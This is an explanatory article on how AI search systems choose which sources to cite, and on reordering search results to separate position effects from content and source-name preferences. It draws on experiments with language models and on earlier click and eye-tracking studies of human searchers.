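# Reordering Search Results to Test Why an AI System Cites a Source

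## How an AI search system comes to cite a source

AI search systems such as ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity answer questions in prose and attach links to web pages that support the answers. Each combines a search engine, which finds pages, with a language model, which reads some of them and writes the answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a specific web address that the system identifies as a source supporting its response.

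A citation doesn't show why an AI search system chose a page. The system may have picked it because it was at the top of the search results, or because of something in the page. Researchers try to separate the two by giving the model the same results in a different order and checking whether it still cites the same page or cites whichever page is now in that position.

### From a question to a citation

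Suppose a dog owner asks an AI search system whether the Marlow 3, an invented cordless vacuum cleaner, copes with dog hair. The search returns three reviews: one in a national magazine, one on a test laboratory's website and one on a hobbyist's blog. All three mention that the battery runs for about 25 minutes at full power. The system replies that the Marlow 3 picks up dog hair well but that the battery lasts only about 25 minutes, and it cites the magazine.

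When a query comes in, a search engine searches its index, a collection of pages it stored beforehand, rather than the live web. Google says it builds its index using automated programs called crawlers, which discover and download pages. It then analyses the pages and stores what it learns in a large database. Many pages never enter the index. A site's owner can block the crawler, Google may judge the content too poor, and where several pages carry much the same text, Google picks one to represent the group. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet (a short extract).

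The model often has to decide first whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for things like current prices and recent news, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A question about a particular vacuum cleaner would probably trigger a search.

The system then writes search queries, which rarely use the user's own words. Google calls one version of this step "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might also produce a query on the best herbicides and another on removing weeds without chemicals. For the Marlow 3, the queries might be "Marlow 3 review pet hair" and "Marlow 3 battery life". The wording already affects which sources could be cited, since a review that never uses the phrase "pet hair" may match the first query badly.

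The search engine finds pages in its index that match each query and puts them in order, and a page's place in that order is its rank. Google aims to return the most relevant and highest-quality pages, based on hundreds of factors that include the searcher's location. If the system sends several queries, it may have to merge the resulting lists. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed questions through the programming interface to ChatGPT's search and found that one search call sends about four queries and returns a single pooled list in a new order. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, likewise describe a separate reranking component that scores the retrieved pages for relevance and credibility. When results are reordered like this, the rank that matters is the one in the final list. Suppose the magazine ranks first in that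 list, the laboratory second and the blog third.

The model now receives the results as text. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), each search returns up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address. The content can be a couple of sentences or a long stretch of the page. A source's position is its place in the text the model reads. Position normally equals rank, because the software hands the results over in the engine's order, but the two can differ. An experimenter can shuffle the list, or a filter can remove results from it. Anthropic's newer search tool, for example, lets Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant material before it reads the results. If that code discarded the magazine, the laboratory's review would move up to first position while its rank stayed at two.

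Some systems then open pages. OpenAI lists three actions for its search tool: running a search, opening a page and looking for something within a page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves the full text at a given address, and the model can then search again. The order of the results can matter again when the model chooses which pages to open. If it opens only the magazine's review, it reads that review in full but has only snippets from the other two when it writes its answer.

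Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. These cover only part of what it consulted, and OpenAI provides a separate list of every address retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations. Liu and colleagues treat retrieval, citation and use as distinct stages, because the system can retrieve a page without citing it, or cite a page while drawing little from it. The Marlow 3 answer cites the magazine for the battery life, but all three reviews give that fact, so a link to any of them would be correct and no fact-checker would catch the choice. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) calls this kind of decision citation allocation, to distinguish it from whether a cited page supports the sentence.

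### Four explanations of the same link

The system may have cited the magazine's review because it came first. In that case, it would have cited the laboratory's review if that one had come first with the same text. This would be a position effect, which is a change in a source's chance of being cited, chosen or believed when only its position changes.

The model may instead have cited the magazine because of its text. The magazine might state the battery life in one clear sentence, with the power setting, while the laboratory leaves it in a table and the blogger writes "half an hour if you're lucky". A content preference is a preference for a source because of what its text says, and it stays with the text when the order of the results changes. The preferred text is not necessarily better, since a model could favour confident phrasing over careful measurement.

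The system could also have chosen the magazine because of its name, in which case it would have passed over the same words under the blogger's web address. A source-label preference is a preference for a source because of its displayed name or web address, with the text held fixed. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) study this as "latent source preference" in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, giving models passages of identical meaning under different publishers' names. Song and colleagues use "source preference" more widely, for favouring one site's items over another's when both satisfy the request equally well. This can come from the label or from other differences between the items.

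The remaining possibility is that a better page never reached the model. Imagine that another owner of the Marlow 3 kept it for two years, timed the battery every month and published the figures. Her page would have been the best source for the answer, but the search engine's index lacked it, no query matched it, or it ranked too low to make the list. The model would then have cited the magazine without comparing it to her page, and the way the model compares sources would not explain why her page was missing.

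More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The magazine may have a slightly better text and a familiar name, and also benefit from being listed first. The useful question is usually how much each contributes.

### Why ordinary logs cannot separate them

A company that runs an AI search system can record, for every answer, which results the model received, in what order, and which of them it cited. If the system cites top results far more often than lower ones, that pattern alone doesn't establish that the model cites them because they come first.

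Selvam and Ghosh point out that search engines place more relevant and higher-quality pages earlier, and that the agent itself chose the queries that produced the ranking. A model that ignored order completely and judged every page on its text would therefore still cite the top results most. Because position and quality vary together, we cannot tell from the records which one caused the citations, a problem statisticians call confounding.

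A little algebra shows how complete the problem is. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a standard model of how people click on search results, and the same form will serve for citations. It gives the chance of a click as

*P* = σ(*a* + *b*)

where *a* depends only on the position, *b* depends only on how relevant the page is to the query, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the dog owner's question goes through the system a thousand times, always with the reviews in the same order, and that the system cites the magazine in 73% of answers, the laboratory in 50% and the blog in 27% (an answer can cite more than one). For these percentages *a* + *b* must equal 1, 0 and −1. One way to get there is to set every position term to 0 and give the pages 1, 0 and −1, in which case order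 has no effect whatever. Another is to set every page term to 0 and give the positions 1, 0 and −1, and now the text has no effect. Splitting the difference works too. Whatever one adds to the term for a position, one can subtract from the term for the page that sits there, and the predicted percentages do not move.

Even a million runs with the results in the same order would only measure the 73% more precisely, without showing how much of it is due to the page's position and how much to the page itself. To separate the two, experimenters reorder the results so that the same page appears in more than one position.

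Hager and colleagues show that an analyst can, in principle, isolate the effect of position by adjusting for the measured quality of each page, provided that pages with similar measured features turn up at different positions and that relevance changes smoothly with those features. In practice, the search engine may rank on signals that the analyst does not have, and the analyst can then mistake unmeasured quality for an effect of position. Natural changes in ranking help only to the extent that they are unrelated to relevance. If the magazine is first today and third tomorrow, the model may have written a new query that the magazine's review fits less well, and the review may therefore also be less useful in the answer.

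The effect of the publisher's name is also hard to isolate, since a well-known magazine may both rank higher and employ better reviewers. Song and colleagues therefore do not accept a higher selection rate as proof of source preference, because one site's items may fit the request better or appear in better positions. The owner with two years of battery timings does not appear in the records at all. Even OpenAI's full list of retrieved addresses does not include pages that the search failed to return, so somebody would have to look for her page by other means.

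### What each cause would call for

If the system cites the magazine because of its position in the results, any page listed first would have the same advantage, and rewriting the laboratory's review would not address the cause. The remedy is to change how the system presents results to the model, for example by running the question with several orders and combining the answers.

A content preference may not need fixing. The dog owner would want the model to pick the page that states the answer most clearly and completely. But if the model picks pages based on a feature that has little to do with accuracy, the preference is a fault, and the developer has to change the model's training or instructions.

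A preference for certain source labels is the clearest case of a system favouring somebody, and a developer could counter it by hiding publishers' names while the model chooses. Some caution is needed, though, because a publisher's record of careful testing is evidence that a sensible human reader would take into account. It is harder to determine whether the weight a model gives to a publisher's name matches that publisher's record.

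When pages are missing from the search results, the remedy is broader queries, longer result lists or a better index. Changing how the model weighs the three reviews it received will not bring in the fourth. An index can also favour some publishers over others, but that bias comes from the search engine, and a model with no preferences of its own would still pass it on.

Publishers also need to work out why a system did or didn't cite them. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) offer companies a rule of thumb. A company should improve its content if the answer cites its pages but recommends a rival first, and improve its search ranking if the answer doesn't cite its pages at all. The second part of the rule is too simple, because the system may have retrieved the laboratory's review without citing it. A higher rank might then help or do nothing, depending on why the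 model didn't cite the review.

Knowing why the system cited the magazine also helps the dog owner. If the reason was the magazine's position in the results, the laboratory's review is probably in the list of sources and just as good. If the best review never entered the list, asking the system to look again at the same results won't find it, and the owner needs a different search.

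## What reordering the results can and cannot show

A reordering test changes only the order of the results, not their text, names or web addresses. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the citation can change even when the order stays the same. Each order therefore needs several runs. If the system cites the magazine in seven of ten runs when the magazine is listed first and in six of ten when it is listed second, the difference could easily be due to chance.

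### Choosing the orders

In the simplest design, the two-order swap, the experimenter shows the model the same two sources, say the magazine and the laboratory, in both orders. This is a form of counterbalancing, which means showing the same items in several orders so that each appears equally often in each position. Vishwakarma and colleagues run each order five times, so one question about one pair takes ten runs.

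Counterbalancing a list in full means running every possible order, so that each item appears in each position equally often and next to each of the others equally often. The number of orders grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of *k* results has *k*! possible orders (*k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1), so three reviews have 6 orders and four have 24. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested all six orders of three résumés and all 24 orders of four paint colours. But ten results have 3,628,800 orders, and testing 100 questions with five runs per order would take about 1.8 billion runs.

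Shuffling the list at random a fixed number of times takes fewer runs. It works for a list of any length, and the experimenter can choose how many orders to draw, but with only a few shuffles, some pages can appear in a position more often than others. With ten results and ten random orders, each page has about a 35% chance of never coming first.

Cyclic rotation avoids this with only *k* orders. In each new order every item moves up one place and the top item goes to the bottom:

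- magazine, laboratory, blog
- laboratory, blog, magazine
- blog, magazine, laboratory

Rotating the list puts every review in every position once, so ten results need only ten orders. Song and colleagues rotate whole lists of live search results this way. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise probabilities as evidence comes in, also uses rotation and includes a proof of when averaging over the rotations removes the position effect exactly. The effect has to be additive, meaning that a position adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points for every item. If first position adds 10 points, second adds nothing and third subtracts 10, each review gets all three adjustments and they cancel. But if first position adds 30 points to the magazine and only 5 to the blog, and the other two positions have the same effects as before, the magazine's average comes out about 7 points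 too high and the blog's about 2 points too low.

Rotation balances positions but leaves most neighbours unchanged. In the three orders above, the laboratory comes directly after the magazine twice and never directly after the blog. *Latin Eulerian Numbers* (2026), a mathematics paper, gives the general rule that in a cyclic set of *n* orders, each item is directly followed by the same item in *n* − 1 of them, and no other pairs of neighbours occur. With ten results, the page that started second comes directly after the page that started first in nine of the ten orders. This matters if a page's chance of being cited depends on what the model has just read. The laboratory's figure of 25 minutes may look redundant right after the magazine has given it, and under rotation, that would look like a weakness in the laboratory's text.

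A different set of orders sometimes works better than rotation without being any larger. With four sources A, B, C and D, the experimenter can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each source still takes every position once, and each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours occurs exactly once. No set of three orders does this for three sources, so the experimenter needs all six possible orders.

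Rotation can also miss changes. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) rotated the answer options of multiple-choice questions and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The flip rate over the rotations is only a lower bound on the rate over all *k*! orders of *k* options, because a choice can stay the same in every rotation and still change in an order that rotation never produces.

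The remaining design moves one item through the list while the others keep their order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), which studies models that sort search results, took the top 20 passages for a query and put the relevant one at each position from 1 to 20. This takes *k* orders and produces a curve of performance by position, but only for that item. Doing the same for every item in a list of ten takes 82 different orders. Moving one item also shifts others. When the magazine drops from first to third, the laboratory and the blog each move up a place.

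### Separating content from position

With two sources, a short formula turns the results of a swap into one number for the sources and one for their positions. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a version of it to analyse 252,000 trials:

logit *P*(A cited first) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*X*

Here *P* is the probability that the first citation in the answer goes to source A and not to source B. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). *X* is +0.5 when A comes first in the results and −0.5 when B does. The term *b*₀ measures the preference for A once position has evened out, and *b*₁ measures the effect of position. (The full version has extra terms because repeated runs of the same pair tend to resemble each other.)

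Showing both orders gives two equations for the two unknowns, whereas a fixed order gives only one. Suppose the system cites the magazine 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second, and otherwise cites the laboratory. The odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so

*b*₀ + *b*₁/2 = ln 9
*b*₀ − *b*₁/2 = ln 1.5

Adding the equations gives exp(*b*₀) = √(9 × 1.5), or about 3.7. Subtracting them gives exp(*b*₁) = 9/1.5 = 6. With position evened out, the odds favour the magazine by 3.7 to 1, or a 79% chance of getting the citation. Moving the magazine from second place to first multiplies its odds by 6. Position has a large effect, but the magazine is still cited more often in both orders.

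Suppose the system cites the magazine 90% of the time when it comes first but only 20% when it comes second. The odds are 9 and 0.25, so exp(*b*₀) is 1.5 and exp(*b*₁) is 36. The system still slightly favours the magazine, but the laboratory gets 80% of the citations when it comes first. Position can reverse the system's preference in this way when half of *b*₁ is larger than *b*₀.

The figure for "content" covers everything that moves with the source, including the publisher's name unless the experimenter has hidden or replaced it. Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced brands and publishers with fictional ones for this reason. The figure also depends on how *X* is coded. If *X* were 1 when the magazine comes first and 0 otherwise, exp(*b*₀) would be the odds with the magazine in second place, and the first example would give 1.5 for content instead of 3.7.

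The formula also assumes that position multiplies the odds by the same factor for every pair. Two percentages can't test this assumption, because the formula has two unknowns and can always fit them. The simple average of 90% and 60% is 75%, while the formula gives 79%, and a single pair of sources can't show which is better. Longer lists and larger sets of pairs make it possible to test this assumption. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) extends the approach to lists of eight products with a model called a conditional logit. Each product gets a score, its position adds to or subtracts from the score, and its chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to the total. The model measures the position terms for places one to seven relative to place eight.

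### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

A position effect does little harm to the user if it only breaks ties between sources the model otherwise rates as equal. If all three reviews state the battery life equally clearly, the dog owner loses nothing when the system cites whichever comes first, although the publishers may care which one it cites. Distortion is worse, because the order makes the model choose a source it would otherwise have rated lower.

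In the formula, pure tie-breaking means that *b*₀ is zero, as when a system cites the magazine 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. If the rates are 90% and 20%, there is a slight preference for the magazine, but the order often outweighs it. Telling the two cases apart takes many runs, and it is impossible if the system always cites whatever comes first.

Yin and colleagues found a way around that last problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between two résumés, or between two paint colours for a child's room, always in both orders. The options were sorted into four grades of quality, and both options in a pair came from the same grade. The researchers then varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 a model almost always gives its most likely answer, and at 1 its answers vary.

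Yin and colleagues call a model's preference robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0. If it picks the same position in both orders, it may be indifferent, or the position effect may be masking a preference. To distinguish these cases, they repeat the comparison many times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. If the model picks one option in significantly more than half of these runs, they call the preference fragile. Otherwise, they treat the model as indifferent.

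They use made-up values to explain why this works. In their example, the model assigns a value of 5 to option *a* and 5.1 to option *b*, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins, so the two look equal. If a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 is also added to the first option's value, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Across both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the runs, which makes the preference for *b* visible.

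At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for all 12 pairs of colours (four grades for each of three models). At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 pairs, and for one résumé in five of 12 pairs. Llama 3 8B, for instance, chose hot pink over burgundy in 65% of comparisons at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it nearly always chose whichever colour came second, so it chose burgundy half the time.

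So position can overturn a real preference, but the preferences in this experiment were weak. The researchers chose pairs in which neither option won consistently, and nine of the 13 significant preferences were closer than 60 to 40. The experiment doesn't show that order would lead a model to choose a bad source over a clearly better one.

Other evidence also suggests that order matters most when the options are close. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that models changed their answers mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had AI agents shop for products and found that 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when the options were matched, typically favouring the product they viewed second. Order could produce these results by breaking ties or by distorting slight preferences, and only repeated runs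 like those Yin and colleagues used could distinguish the two.

Yin and colleagues also found that whether a model favours the first or second option depends on the quality of the options. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour in 98% of comparisons between the best colours, 89% in the next grade, 31% in the one below and 21% among the worst. With résumés, it chose the first in 100% of comparisons between the best and 0% between the weakest. The other two models also shifted from the first option to the second as quality fell. So did a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which chose the first colour 91% of the time among the best and 2% among the worst. With three options, some models favoured the middle one in certain grades.

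Nobody asked these models to cite anything, so the pattern may not carry over to search results. If it does, an experiment could show a strong advantage for the first position when it uses only excellent reviews and the opposite when it uses poor ones.

### From the result to the cause

Reordering the results shows whether the system cites whichever page is in a certain position or keeps citing the same page when it moves. Either outcome has more than one possible cause, and telling those causes apart takes a further test.

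| What the citation does when the order changes | Likely cause | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| It stays with the position, whichever page is there | Position effect | Remove item numbers or letters, to separate the displayed number from the place in the text. Tell the model that the order is random, to see whether it was trusting the ranking |
| It follows the page, even with names and web addresses hidden | Content preference | Change one feature of the text at a time |
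| It follows the page, but only while the name is visible | Source-label preference | Swap the names between pages and see whether the citation follows the name |
| It changes, but follows neither position nor page | Neighbouring pages, or chance | Repeat the same order, then use orders that vary the neighbours |

Even the first row can be hard to apply. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) shuffled conflicting pieces of evidence and estimated how much each contributed to the model's answer. "Evidence 1" still dominated after the shuffle, with 59% of the contribution in one set of four items for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the paper treats this as position bias. That is right if "Evidence 1" means whichever item came first after the shuffle. If it means the item that came first originally, the figure suggests that the model preferred that item's content.

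Masking a source has to cover more than the web address, because publishers' names also appear in titles and text. Song and colleagues first hid the names everywhere, then restored the addresses, and finally restored the original text. Hiding the names weakened the models' preferences for certain sources. But masking also removes information, which may itself change a model's choices. Swapping names avoids this problem because every page still has one. When Song and colleagues put the names of preferred and dispreferred sources on the same items, every model chose them more often under the preferred names, in every domain tested.

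When the first search result is also numbered "1", the model could be responding to its position or its number. No study appears to have separated the two for search results. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the first option is usually labelled A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) shuffled the letters independently of the options' positions in one test and removed them in another. Removing the letters greatly reduced the models' bias toward certain options, while shuffling them changed it little, so the paper concluded that the letters were a main cause. The remaining bias varied between models and tasks.

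*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes that conclusion. It repeated the shuffling test and considered the result inconclusive because models differed so much. It then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, but the bias persisted and changed unpredictably when the symbols moved. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models wrote multiple-choice questions without letters, they put the correct answer first more often. Removing numbers from a results list could likewise strengthen the effect of position. A cleaner test would rotate the numbers separately from the pages, so that the review at the top sometimes has a "3" beside it. For *k* results, this takes *k*² combinations, or nine for three results and 100 for ten.

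A model may treat a high place in the results as evidence that a source is reliable or relevant. If so, telling the model that the order is random should shrink the position effect. If the effect comes from how the model processes long texts, this information should make less difference.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) includes a similar test. Seven models read sets of 45 documents, in some cases after a warning that an untrusted ranker might have overrepresented one viewpoint. This warning concerns which documents the ranker selected, not their order. It also includes an instruction to assess claims on their merits, which could change the models' behaviour by itself. A test for search results would need to inform the models only that the order is random. If the effect persisted, the cause would still be uncertain, since a model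 may accept that the order is random but fail to correct for it.

### A control that misses the effect

One way to check for a position effect is to give the model two identical texts. They differ only in position, so if the model consistently chose the first or the second, position would have to be the reason. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tried this with AI judges, models that compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400.

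On this evidence alone, neither judge has a position effect. But order did affect both in another part of the study, where the two answers had the same substance and one also displayed citations, such as source titles and evidence blocks. On 200 such pairs about general knowledge, Claude picked the answer with citations in 51% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47%, with most of the rest being ties. Both rates depended on which answer came first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect arises only once one answer displays citations. They left a third judge, GPT-5.5, out of the identical-text control because order had changed its results by only 2.7 percentage points, so the control can't show that GPT-5.5 is free of position effects.

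Another possible explanation is that identical texts are too easy a test. If the judge is allowed to declare a tie, a tie is the obvious answer, and position doesn't affect it. The models in *Fragile Preferences* had to choose one option, and they showed very strong position effects on pairs that were nearly equal. A better control would use two pages that are equally good but visibly different, and would make the model cite one of them. It would also be closer to real search, where the system has to decide which pages to cite and the pages are rarely identical.

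### What reordering leaves open

Reordering tests only the pages the search returned, so a system could cite the same review in every order and still miss the owner's two years of battery timings because the search didn't return them.

Averages over orders can also hide how often a system's citations depend on order. Suppose two systems each answer many questions from three results, with every list shown in all three rotations, and both give 47% of their citations to the first position and 27% to each of the others. The first system might change its citation with the order on only 20% of questions, and always cite the first result on those. The second might change on 60% of questions, with a much weaker preference for the first result, so its users would get order-dependent citations three times as often. Ok and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the shares, a common measure of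 unevenness, is exactly the flip rate (the share of questions on which the citation changes) multiplied by the unevenness among the questions that flip. They recommend reporting both factors, since the product alone cannot distinguish the two systems.

Averaging over different kinds of sources causes a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini had a very strong preference for the first option when the colours were good, and the preference reversed when they were poor. Averaged across the four grades of colour, it chose the first option 60% of the time, which looks like a mild preference for the first position. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) had models describe lists of topics in different orders and also found that the effects varied between models and topics. Experimenters need to report results separately for each group of questions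 and sources before combining them.

A system that cites the same page in every order may still be citing the wrong one. Ok and colleagues tested a remedy that combines a model's answers to each order and its reverse. Answers changed less often, but partly because the model consistently chose the same wrong option. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied AI judges that assign scores, and compared ten runs that balanced the order of the possible scores with ten that kept the order fixed. The balanced runs agreed detectably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for judges with a strong position bias. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

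A stable choice also doesn't show why the system made it. If the system cites the magazine in all six orders, the reason may be that the magazine states the battery life in one clear sentence, that its name is familiar, or that its figure matches something the model learned in training. Reordering the reviews changes none of these. Hiding the name can rule out some explanations, though the model might still recognise the magazine's style. To find out whether the clear sentence is responsible, an experimenter has to rewrite it, leave the rest of the review unchanged, and repeat the test in all six orders.

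## Experiments that reordered results for human searchers

Researchers began reordering search results for people about twenty years ago, because search companies wanted to learn from clicks which pages were relevant. A click is as hard to interpret as a citation, since a person may click a page because it looked relevant or because it was at the top. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) studied this problem by changing the order of Google's results and tracking users' eye movements.

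### Swapping and reversing Google's results

The researchers first recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched Google in the ordinary way. They recruited 34 students and obtained usable recordings for 29. Each student answered ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of a named statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often, either because Google had put the better page first or because they favoured the first position itself.

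For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 students and obtained usable eye-tracking data for 16. Of these, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. The students typed their own queries, and software between the browser and Google changed the order before the page appeared. None of them suspected any manipulation. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked.

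In the normal and swapped conditions together, students clicked exactly one of the top two results on 84 results pages. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Result the judges rated more relevant | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

When the two results were equally relevant, the first got 20 of the 24 clicks, so searchers used position to break the tie. The first result still got 15 of 24 clicks when the second was more relevant, so position sometimes outweighed a real difference in quality. Relevance also mattered, because the second result got a much larger share of the clicks when it was more relevant.

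The formula for a two-order swap gives rough estimates of the effects of relevance and position. The odds of clicking the more relevant result were 34/2 = 17 when it came first and 9/15 = 0.6 when it came second. After adjusting for position, the odds favour the more relevant result by about 3.2 to 1, and moving it from second to first multiplies the odds by about 28. Both figures are rough because one count is only 2, and the calculation compares different pairs of pages rather than the same pair in both orders.

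The swapped condition addresses a less obvious problem. In Google's own order, the better page might be better by a wide margin when it comes first but only slightly better when it comes second. Students who ignored position could then still click the better page more often when it came first. Swapping the top two results put Google's top result second, but the more relevant result still got a larger share of single clicks when it came first (15 of 16) than when it came second (7 of 17). *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the same study, reports a *p*-value of 0.003 for this difference and for the one in the normal condition. The test treats the results pages as independent, although each student contributed many, so it probably overstates the certainty.

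Reversing the list moved the average click from position 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if the students had chosen by position alone, and would have moved to about 8.3 in a list of ten if they had clicked the same pages as before. The actual figure is much closer to 2.66. The students also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and the pages they clicked were less relevant on average.

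*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) used the same three conditions and also found that students strongly favoured higher links, even when these looked less relevant. Students who received worse rankings examined the results more carefully but still did not do as well. Five of the paper's six authors also worked on the 2005 study, so the two papers should probably be treated as one body of evidence.

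### Different results in Dublin and Hamburg

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran an experiment with 30 science students in Dublin. The students answered 16 questions about computer science using an imitation of Google that showed some result lists in the normal order and others in reverse. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks in the normal order and 10% when it was at the bottom. Google's tenth result received 2% in the normal order and 41% when it was at the top.

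The students could have recognised the better results. When 14 other students sorted the results in a sample of the lists, shown in random order, their average rankings agreed closely with Google's. So the searchers in Dublin often clicked a poor result even though a visibly better one was further down the page.

Students in Hamburg did this much less when *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated Pan and colleagues' design with 25 participants. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Participants spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed page and 16.5 on a normal one, and half of them found the best result at the bottom. Position was a better predictor than relevance of where they looked, but relevance was by far the better predictor of what they clicked.

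The tasks may explain part of the difference. Half of the Hamburg tasks were to find a specific web page, such as a zoo's official homepage, which is easy to recognise wherever it appears in the results. The Dublin questions were about facts that several pages might contain, so a student could often find the answer by clicking the first plausible result. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was lower in the results, especially when they were looking for a fact.

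The Hamburg students may also have been unusually good searchers, since most of them studied library and information science. They rated the relevance of the results themselves, right after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but someone who has just clicked a page and found the answer there may rate it more highly for that reason. This would make relevance seem to influence clicks more than it did.

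### Not looking, or looking and trusting

People may click lower results less because they never look at them. Or they may look at several results and still choose the top one because they take its rank as a sign that it is better (trust in rank). A search engine could address the first cause by making lower results easier to see, but that would do little about trust in rank.

The eye recordings showed that the Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, so a lack of attention to the second did not seem to explain why the first got so many more clicks. Joachims and colleagues concluded in 2005 that the students trusted Google's ordering.

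Their own data leave room for doubt, though, because students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. The eye tracker missed some glances (it recorded a look at the first result before only 91% of the clicks on it), but in many cases the students had probably not compared the two. The 2007 paper concludes only that position influenced clicks and offers trust as a conjecture.

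Keane and colleagues suggest that people may instead be satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who reads down the list and clicks the first acceptable result will favour the top even if they have no opinion of Google. In support, they cite an earlier experiment by O'Brien and Keane in which people still favoured the top when the results appeared as plain text lists. But satisficing doesn't easily explain why someone would look at two results and choose the worse one, unless the difference was small or the person judged relevance differently from the judges.

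The Cornell, Dublin and Hamburg researchers all kept the reordering secret from participants. Telling some participants that the order was random would have tested for trust directly.

### The click model

The position-based click model expresses the first explanation as a formula:

*P*(click) = *e*ₖ × *r*

Here *e*ₖ is the chance that a person examines the result at position *k*, and *r* is the chance that they click the page after examining it. Suppose people always examine the first result but examine the third only half the time. If 40% of people who examine the magazine's review of the Marlow 3 click it, then 40% of searchers will click it when it is first and 20% when it is third.

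If *e*ₖ is known, dividing by it corrects for position. Dividing the 20% by 0.5 gives 40% again, which is the magazine's appeal with position removed. Search companies use this method, called inverse propensity weighting, to train ranking systems on clicks. But logs with a fixed order can't be used to estimate *e*ₖ, for the same reason that they can't be used to separate position from content in citations.

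The model assumes that position affects only whether people look. Wang, Li and colleagues, a group from Google and Cornell, drop the related assumption that a clicked page is always relevant. Their model, TrustPBM, adds errors in judgement that depend on position. One way to write the idea is

*P*(click) = *e*ₖ × [*r* × *g*ₖ + (1 − *r*) × *f*ₖ]

where *r* is now the chance that the page is really relevant, *g*ₖ is the chance that someone who examines a relevant page at position *k* clicks it, and *f*ₖ is the same chance for an irrelevant page. Trust in rank makes both *g*ₖ and *f*ₖ higher near the top.

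Suppose people who examine the first result click it 95% of the time if it is relevant and 40% if it isn't, and that in third position these figures fall to 80% and 10%. They still examine the third result only half the time, so their clicks are:

| | First position | Third position | Third, corrected for examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant page | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Irrelevant page | 40% | 5% | 10% |

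Even after the correction for examination, the irrelevant page looks four times as good in first position as in third. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that in real systems too, weighting clicks only by the chance that people saw a page does not remove the effect of trust.

The example also suggests a way to tell the models apart. If position affects only examination, moving a page from third to first multiplies its clicks by the same number whatever the page, here 2. If position also affects trust, the move multiplies the relevant page's clicks by about 2.4 and the irrelevant page's by 8.

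Another approach avoids estimating *e*ₖ. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues tested a rule that ranks a clicked result above every unclicked result higher up. Its preferences matched the judges' 83% of the time in the second phase, and swapping or reversing the list did not significantly change that accuracy. The rule learns only from clicks that skip a higher result, so it cannot use a click on the first result to determine whether that page was better than the ones below it.

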